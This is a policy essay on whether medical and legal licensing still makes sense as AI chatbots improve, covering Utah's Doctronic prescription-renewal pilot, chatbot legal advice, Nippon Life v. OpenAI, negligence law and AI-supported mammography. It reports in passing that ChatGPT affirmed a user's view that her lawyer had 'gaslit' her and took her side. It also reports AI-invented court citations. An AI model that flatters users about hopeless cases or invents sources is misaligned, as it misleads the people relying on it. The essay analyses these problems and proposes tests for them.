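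American states and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate that licensing cut deaths among mothers by about 7%.

Research on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, gives mixed results. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits on their work without a doctor raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no visible benefit in infant deaths. Chan and Chen, in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), studied emergency departments for military veterans, where chance largely determined who treated a patient. Patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer than patients of doctors and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next month. Even so, a randomly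 chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor about 38% of the time. A medical degree is therefore a rough proxy for skill, and it matters more in an emergency than at a routine check-up.

Patients who cannot judge the quality of a doctor probably cannot judge that of a medical chatbot either, but regulators can check a chatbot more easily. They can give one program thousands of test cases before the public uses it, which no examiner could do with each new doctor. If the tests resemble the work, this would weaken the case for using a diploma as a proxy for quality.

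### AI against doctors

Many of the best-known tests use written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI started with a short description, then had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price. Microsoft's best system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising doctors, who worked on a smaller set of the cases, averaged 20%. However, the doctors could not consult colleagues or search the internet, and the journal had chosen the cases because they were puzzling. The exercise also included no healthy patients, so it could not show how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who had none.

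Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE, Google's chatbot for diagnostic interviews, in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The text format favoured AMIE, since doctors normally see and hear their patients. In 2026 Google and a Boston hospital reported a small study in which 100 real patients talked to AMIE before an appointment. A doctor watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good overall as the doctors', though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

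These results are strong evidence that AI can reason well about a case. They do not show how often patients come to harm when licensed professionals use AI (h₁ in the tax example) or how often patients would come to harm if the licence were abolished (h₀), and both figures are needed to judge a licence.

The best evidence on the first comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), which studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of likely mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped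 run the study. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because Kenyan clinics rely heavily on clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors.

The best evidence on the second is discouraging. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and did not always pick the right answer from those the model offered. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking for missing details. But the result shows that a program's exam score can be a poor guide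 to what happens when patients use it without a professional.

None of these trials enrolled enough patients, or followed them long enough, to measure deaths or rare injuries. They also did not test what happens when one faulty update reaches every patient at once.

### Utah waives the rules for Doctronic

Doctronic is a telehealth company whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the chatbot checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to one of Doctronic's physicians, and the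 patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. It relies on Utah's regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends chosen rules for a limited time, under supervision, to see what happens. The state agreed to three main waivers:

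1. Its licensing division will not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice.
2. The software does not have to meet every duty of a telehealth provider. For example, it need not give patients access to their medical records.
3. The division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as that clinician has no direct contact with the patient or with another provider.

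The agreement covers one company and one task for 12 months, and patients keep their right to sue.

HLTH (2026) reported that the software is allowed to renew 191 common drugs, including those for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, mental health conditions and birth control, though the list attached to the agreement has 192 numbered entries. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose, and the programme excludes narcotics, stimulants, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Some drugs on the list, such as the blood thinner apixaban, still need care. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can be addictive.

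The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement allows sampling only in this third phase, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second. The state has since made the first phase stricter by requiring 250 renewals for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase, and the state must still approve the move.

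The Doctronic agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. By contrast, Utah's pilot with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, requires more than 98% agreement with clinicians at first and more than 99% later, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

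Out of 1,000 requests, the software would approve about 720, and a physician would want to know more before approving 65 of those. It would escalate 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients some delay, but it would probably also mean approving some of the 193 escalated requests that physicians thought needed a human.

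A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians accepted the software's decision. The second review could only raise this figure, because it covered only cases where the first physician had disagreed with the software. A fairer check would also have sent a second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

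The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom that it failed to ask about or that the patient forgot to mention. Access to patients' health records would help. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring this access, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists "improved" requirements on records among the planned changes. Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation, but Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests that one model will often miss another's mistakes.

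Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. Rare injuries are even harder to detect. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.24%, or 2,400 per million.

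The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, but no results appear to be public yet. Its slides report that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also noted that outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

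Doctronic's application also cited a paper comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the paper. It also studied urgent care, which is a different task from renewing a drug that somebody has taken for years.

### The medical board objects

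On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that assessment, they argued, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

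The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the software must itself carry out the kind of assessment the board wanted, and that the board's role was only advisory. It complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting.

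The state's main reason was a good one for not suspending the first phase, but it does not justify the third, when physicians will see only a sample. The board compared the software with careful practice, but Doctronic argued in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than what it replaces. Nobody has measured this in the pilot, because the agreement does not provide for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

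The dispute has since eased, and the state and the board have set up a joint working group. Outside doctors remain worried, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The state has to decide on any extension, and it does not appear to have announced a decision.

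Utah has gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's software examines photographs of an adult's face and issues a first prescription for acne. It offers only creams and other skin treatments from an approved list, and does not handle severe cases. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Acne is a low-risk condition, but the software now makes the diagnosis, which Doctronic's pilot left to a clinician. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

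Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software may be a medical device that needs federal review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

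### What else a licence does

A medical licence also gives the state power over doctors after they qualify. A board can suspend a doctor for dishonesty, drunkenness or abusing patients, none of which an exam would detect. Because the licence belongs to a person, a doctor who loses it cannot simply practise at another clinic. Licensing also works alongside malpractice insurance, which many hospitals and some states require of doctors, so that an injured patient has a realistic chance of being paid. It also makes a named person answerable for each decision. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), made this point against the Utah pilot when he told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers.

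Utah's pilot provides some of this. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure, and a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. The same page describes the licensing standards for those physicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement, under which the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. A pharmacist with a question has somebody to call, and the physician might still be sued, but the threat of discipline no longer gives that physician a reason to check the software's work. The state can instead end the pilot at any time, which would be a serious penalty for the company.

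Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". If states want to do this openly, they need to decide exactly what they are licensing.

One proposal is to license the company behind an AI service. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a model AI Clinical Services Act that treats the company as the health-care provider and gives the regulator 90 days to decide on an application. Bills to enact it failed in Idaho and Iowa. The main strength of this approach is accountability, since a company can be sued, fined and made to buy insurance. Discipline is harder, because suspending the licence would cut off every patient at once, just as suspending a robotaxi company's permit would cut off every rider. The owners could also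 start another company unless the law barred them personally.

A licence is weaker proof of skill when a company holds it. A company may be good at renewing prescriptions and bad at diagnosing chest pain, and it can replace its software overnight. The 90-day limit would prevent the kind of delay that kept New York's one-hand rule in place. But Doctronic was still in its first phase after five months, so a regulator could not gather comparable evidence in 90 days and would have to rely on the company's own tests or grant a provisional licence.

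In October 2026 the AMA published a governance framework that starts from a specific function of a system instead. In Utah, that might be renewing blood pressure drugs for stable patients. This fits the evidence better, because a trial of renewals shows little about diagnosis, and a company would have to make a new case for each function it added. But nobody can discipline a function or make it pay damages, so a company, hospital or doctor still has to answer for it. The AMA's members would be natural candidates, and they have an interest in keeping that work. Legislators should therefore ask what a supervising doctor would check, since a signature alone adds cost but doesn't make patients safer.

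H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

A state could combine the first two approaches by licensing the company and approving each function separately, with a new test after any major change to the software. It would then have an insurable company to discipline, and evidence of how well the software performs each function. Separate approvals would take regulators more work than a single licence, and Utah already has about 40 new pilot proposals waiting for review.

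## Lawyers' exclusive right to give legal advice

In most American states, generally only a lawyer may give legal advice. Anyone else who does so risks committing the unauthorised practice of law, the offence or civil wrong of doing legal work for others without a lawyer's licence. People with legal problems therefore have much less choice than patients, who can take many problems to a nurse practitioner or a pharmacist instead of a doctor.

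### Information and advice

Each state has its own ban, often vaguely worded. *Unauthorized Practice* (Engstrom and Knowlton, 2026) quotes a Mississippi decision under which the practice of law includes "any exercise of intelligent choice in advising another of his legal rights". Most states let anyone give general legal information but allow only lawyers to apply it to a particular person's situation. A nonlawyer may tell a friend that creditors have a limited time to sue, but not that his creditor has missed the deadline and that he should say so in court. The friend may always represent himself.

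In New York, the attorney general can sue people who break the ban on nonlawyers giving legal advice, and courts can hold them in contempt, according to the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). Some violations are crimes. Bar associations enforce the ban in other places, as the Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association did in a case included in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *2024 Unauthorized Practice of Law Seminar* (2024). *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that lawyers start more complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers in a given year.

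The stated reason for barring nonlawyers from giving legal advice is that an untrained adviser will harm a client who cannot tell good advice from bad. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court wrote of protecting litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders", as Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. But the broad modern ban dates largely from the 1930s, when lawyers were short of work and bar leaders openly campaigned against competitors.

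The premise that only lawyers can give competent legal advice was probably too broad long before chatbots. Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of research on advisers who are not lawyers, and concluded that those with specialised training can do competent work. Such advisers have long represented inventors before the US Patent Office and claimants before the Social Security Administration. This is good evidence that some legal work doesn't require a law degree, but much weaker evidence that a general chatbot can do it, because those advisers specialised in one kind of case.

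### People who have no lawyer

A 2015 study cited by Engstrom and Knowlton found that both sides had lawyers in only 24% of civil cases in American state courts. Even a fairly inexperienced lawyer costs about $300 an hour. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of the legal problems that substantially affect them. Legal aid organisations turn away half of the eligible people who ask for help. The ban on non-lawyers giving legal advice contributes to this by removing cheaper advisers whom some people might hire, though it is not the only cause, since others would not seek advice at any price.

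Debt collection lawsuits show what can happen to people whose realistic alternative to an unlicensed adviser is no adviser at all. These suits make up about a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts, the Second Circuit noted, and in 70% to 90% of them the defendant never responds and loses by default. Engstrom and Knowlton cite an audit of 100 debt cases in one county court, where 15% had errors serious enough that the court should not have entered a default judgment. If 80% of defendants default and 15% of those judgments are wrong, 1,000 lawsuits produce about 120 wrongful judgments.

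### AI with a lawyer, and AI alone

Trials with trained users have been encouraging. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six legal tasks to do with one of two AI tools or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and students were more productive on five of the six tasks. Some of the work done with one tool, OpenAI's o1-preview, contained invented material. Students using the other tool, which looked up legal sources, made about as many such errors as those working without AI.

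*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool that helps people check debt cases before a court enters a default judgment. Reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. Such a tool could prevent some of the 120 wrongful judgments without anybody giving the defendants legal advice.

AI does less well without a lawyer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% fully correctly. On a different test, built by the legal AI company Harvey, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of tasks in October 2026, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). The scoring is strict, because one missing precedent can make an answer fail. A lawyer can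 often repair a nearly correct answer, but a layperson may not know that anything is missing. To judge whether the licensing requirement is still justified, one would also need to know how lawyers score on the same tasks.

Even a perfect score on a legal benchmark would leave much of a lawyer's job untested. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that before a test begins, someone has already done part of that job by turning a messy situation into a clear legal question. Benchmarks therefore show reasonably well what AI can do for a lawyer, but they poorly predict how a tenant will fare alone with a chatbot.

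### What chatbots tell laypeople

Escher and colleagues took 65 court rulings on unauthorised practice, in areas such as immigration and foreclosure, and rewrote each as a request from the person who had needed help. They put these requests to 23 AI models and used another model to classify the 26,910 replies. It classified 58.4% as containing advice that the courts had reserved for lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's older models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models generally gave such advice more often.

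In January 2026 Anthropic dropped an instruction for its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. Claude Fable 5, released in June, gave specific legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The policy change may be part of the reason, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The 58.4% figure measures how often chatbots cross the legal line, not how often their advice is bad. To assess the advice itself, Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to read ten conversations each. The lawyers' main complaint was that the chatbots answered without finding out enough about the person asking. For example, chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, which clients tend to overlook when they also have broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots told them about bankruptcy,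 though some might have done better to gain time and sell the house themselves. The panel was small and some of the models were old, but the British trial of medical chatbots found the same failures when members of the public used the chatbots.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by about 2,270 a quarter, while filings by lawyers fell by only about 1,020, so many of the new plaintiffs might otherwise not have sued.

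Cohen-Sasson then used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably drafted. These contained more citations than other self-represented plaintiffs' complaints, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. There was no sign of a higher win rate. AI may have made the complaints worse or led people with weak cases to file. The study cannot separate these explanations, and many recent cases are still open. It also does not show how the same people would have done with a lawyer, or whether some of those who won would never have sued without AI.

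The ban's other premise, that clients cannot judge legal advice, has held up better. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), most people trusted AI at least somewhat on legal matters. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users who had sought legal advice from AI. Some acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. A minority compared answers from several models, which helps a little, but different models often make the same mistake.

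### Invented citations

AI models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. Escher and colleagues report that it contained 2,199 cases by 16 October 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases in it at the start of June, of which about 60% involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers.

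The lawyers' 40% shows that a licence does not prevent false citations. The figure can't be used to compare how careless lawyers and laypeople are, because lawyers file most court papers and the database does not record how many of each group's filings used AI. The total also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

Courts usually penalize the person who signs a filing for its mistakes. By March 2026 they had fined at least 24 self-represented Americans over their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Invented citations may be the easiest legal error for software companies to fix, since a program can check whether a case exists, though checking whether the case supports the argument is harder.

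### Nippon Life against OpenAI

The most direct attempt to apply the ban to an AI company is a lawsuit that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. According to Nippon, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, and he told her that the settlement prevented this. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to pursue the case. Nippon says that more than 60 filings followed, including one with an invented citation.

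Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abusing the legal process. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool, not a person. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. Kalish reported that the case was still pending in October.

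Illinois has had a law since 1917 that specifically forbids corporations to practise law, but Nippon sued under an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals. That choice may matter, because OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person is presumably stronger under the older law. Kalish thinks a human friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, amounted to practising law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a suitable disclaimer. A similar disclaimer would be weaker protection now, because a chatbot can follow it with several pages of advice on the user's own situation.

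Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, not the person who received the advice. Its complaint is about the cost of defending itself against filings it considers baseless, whereas the ban is meant to protect clients. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the dispute is better suited to product liability, the law on defective products. Product liability could apply whether or not lawyers kept their exclusive rights.

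### Upsolve's volunteers

Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people without law degrees to give free advice on New York's one-page form for answering a debt lawsuit. Some of the form's tick boxes require legal knowledge, such as whether the creditor delivered the court papers correctly. One prospective volunteer is the Reverend John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx. Everyone in the case agrees that his advice would break New York's ban on non-lawyers giving legal advice, so Upsolve argues that the ban violates its right to free speech.

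In 2022, a federal judge temporarily stopped New York from enforcing the ban against Upsolve. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order in September 2025. It agreed that the ban restricts speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a test. In March 2026, another judge, Lewis Kaplan, applied the more lenient test and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge to the 2025 decision, and Upsolve has appealed Kaplan's ruling to the Second Circuit, according to Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief*.

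Kaplan reasoned that New York needs to show only that its ban generally serves the public, even if Upsolve's own volunteers would give good advice. In a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he added that "no amount of extrinsic evidence" could show the licensing requirements to be unreasonably burdensome. On this view, evidence that trained volunteers were as good as lawyers would not help Upsolve in court, though it might persuade the legislature.

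Kaplan also noted that Upsolve may publish its training guide online. A debtor could then give the guide to a chatbot and ask which boxes to tick. New York's ban has so far kept a trained pastor from giving free advice about one form, while chatbots advise people on almost any legal problem. The people the ban still stops are probably among the safer advisers. In Salvador's terms, the ban is losing efficacy because it no longer stops much of the conduct it forbids.

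### Arizona and Utah

About a dozen states have loosened lawyers' monopoly on legal advice. Utah's supreme court authorised licensed paraprofessionals in 2018 to advise on several kinds of case. They must have a degree and 1,500 hours of experience, and pass an exam. Arizona followed in 2020 and also lets its paraprofessionals represent clients in court.

In 2020 Arizona and Utah allowed non-lawyers to own firms that provide legal services. Arizona's firms still employ lawyers to do the legal work. Utah used a regulatory sandbox, in which approved companies could also try giving advice through software or people without law licences. David Freeman Engstrom, Natalie Knowlton and Lucy Ricca reported in *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2025) that Arizona had 136 approved firms by April 2025, up from 19 in 2022. The number in Utah had fallen from 39 to 11.

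An earlier Stanford review, in 2022, found little sign of substantial harm to consumers in either state. A low number of complaints is only mildly reassuring, because clients who cannot recognise bad advice won't complain about it. Regulators could learn more by having lawyers audit a random sample of the advice.

Virginia has an older and simpler example. In the 1990s, the state bar wanted only lawyers to handle house sale closings, and the legislature asked for evidence that other providers made more mistakes. Engstrom and Knowlton report that the bar found 31 examples of harm. Federal officials compared that number with tens of thousands of closings over 15 years, and the legislature let the other providers continue. But closings are routine, so this record supports letting software complete standard forms more than it supports letting software handle a deportation case.

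### Confidentiality, loyalty and duties to the court

Lawyers also have duties that do not depend on skill. They must keep clients' secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and not mislead the court. A chatbot could give excellent advice and still leave its user without these protections.

Confidentiality would be the easiest duty to require of a company. A legislature could forbid AI companies to disclose legal conversations, train models on them or use them for advertising. This would be useful because Escher and colleagues found that several models asked users whether they or a relative had ever been deported. Upsolve's volunteers would have had to promise to follow New York's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so these duties need not depend on a law licence.

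Privilege is harder to provide, because it also limits what courts and opponents can demand by letting clients refuse to reveal what they told their lawyer in confidence. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT material as preparation for her case. No company can promise its users privilege, but a legislature could create it without reserving legal advice for lawyers. In 1998, for example, Congress gave a limited privilege to people who take tax advice from accountants, though it does not apply in criminal cases.

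An adviser's loyalty depends partly on who pays it, so a state could ban AI companies from taking payment to steer users towards a particular lawyer or lender, or require them to disclose such payments. Disclosing an AI's aims helped in Erlei's market experiments. But a loyal adviser also has to give unwelcome news. If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's lawyer did so by telling her the case was over, while ChatGPT took her side. A regulator could test for such flattery by giving a model hopeless cases and checking whether it identifies them as hopeless.

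Duties to the court would need the most adaptation. The law could require a company to check that every case its software cites exists, and to pay the other side's costs when one does not. England has tried stricter rules, although it lets anyone give legal advice and reserves only certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised providers. In 2025 its Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small business debts. The software may not propose case law, clients must approve each step, and named solicitors are responsible for the work.

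A lawyer must also refuse to file a baseless claim. Software could decline to draft one, but it would have to judge the claim from the user's description, and people with good cases often describe them badly.

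## The duty of care

Doctors, lawyers and drivers owe other people a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. Failing to take that care is negligence, and the victim can sue for compensation. A court decides afterwards what a reasonable person would have done with the tools available at the time, so a cheap new tool can make an old way of working negligent without any change in the law.

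### Radios on tugboats

The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of strong winds, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but these two had no working receiver. Few tug companies supplied one at the time, though a receiver cost little compared with a barge full of coal. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

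Hand later put this reasoning into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Under the Hand formula, a precaution is due when

B < PL

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the loss if that harm happens. The test for keeping a licence makes the same comparison for a whole state over a year. Hand admitted that judges can rarely quantify these, so in practice the formula is mostly a guide to what they should compare.

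### How an omission becomes negligent

In an invented example, a clinic has one radiologist read each chest X-ray. A second radiologist would catch one more dangerous cancer in every 5,000 scans, and a missed cancer costs the patient $100,000 on average. A second reading therefore prevents an expected loss of $20 a scan. If it costs $30, the clinic may leave it out.

Then a company offers software that catches 60% of the cancers a second radiologist would catch, which prevents an expected loss of $12 a scan. The software costs $1 a scan. It also raises a false alarm on 3% of scans, and each false alarm costs $200 to follow up, which adds an average of $6 a scan. The total burden is $7, so a clinic that still uses one radiologist and no software is now negligent under the formula. If the software raised false alarms on 6% of scans, the burden would be $13, and the clinic could still do without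 the software, even if it were free.

The software also weakens the case for the second radiologist, who would now catch only the remaining 40% of those cancers. The second radiologist would prevent a loss of $8 a scan but still cost $30.

A patient who sues must also prove that the precaution would have made a difference. AI may make this easier, because her lawyer can run the stored scan through the software and see whether it finds the cancer. The lawyer would have to use a version the clinic could have bought at the time, because a newer one might find a cancer that the older one would have missed.

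### Doctors and custom

Courts have usually been more lenient with doctors than with tug owners. In most American malpractice cases, a doctor who did what competent colleagues customarily do has not been negligent. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises an analysis by the law professor Nicholson Price and others, which starts from the rule that doctors are liable only if they depart from the standard of care and the patient is injured as a result. A doctor who ignores good advice from an AI and gives the customary treatment is therefore fairly safe from liability, at least until using the AI becomes customary too.

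Judges have occasionally applied *The T.J. Hooper* to medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court thought the test too cheap and harmless to omit. But only about one person in 25,000 in that age group had the disease. At $5 a test, finding one case would cost about $125,000, not counting the cost of false alarms. The legislature soon passed a law meant to restore the usual standard.

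The lenient rule is weakening. Some states now judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do rather than by what doctors customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new summary that gives courts more room to reject a custom. In a policy brief, the American Medical Association (2024) raised the question of doctors' liability for the "use or non-use" of AI.

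### The second reader in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, because one reader misses cancers that another would catch. This is still true of human readers, but with AI, the second reader might no longer have to be a person.

The best evidence is from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to look at. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

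AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, 29% more than the 262 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some of them might never have caused any harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening and which tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 82 cases against 93. That 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since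 the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so AI support narrowly passed the test of being no worse.

Other results were more encouraging. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

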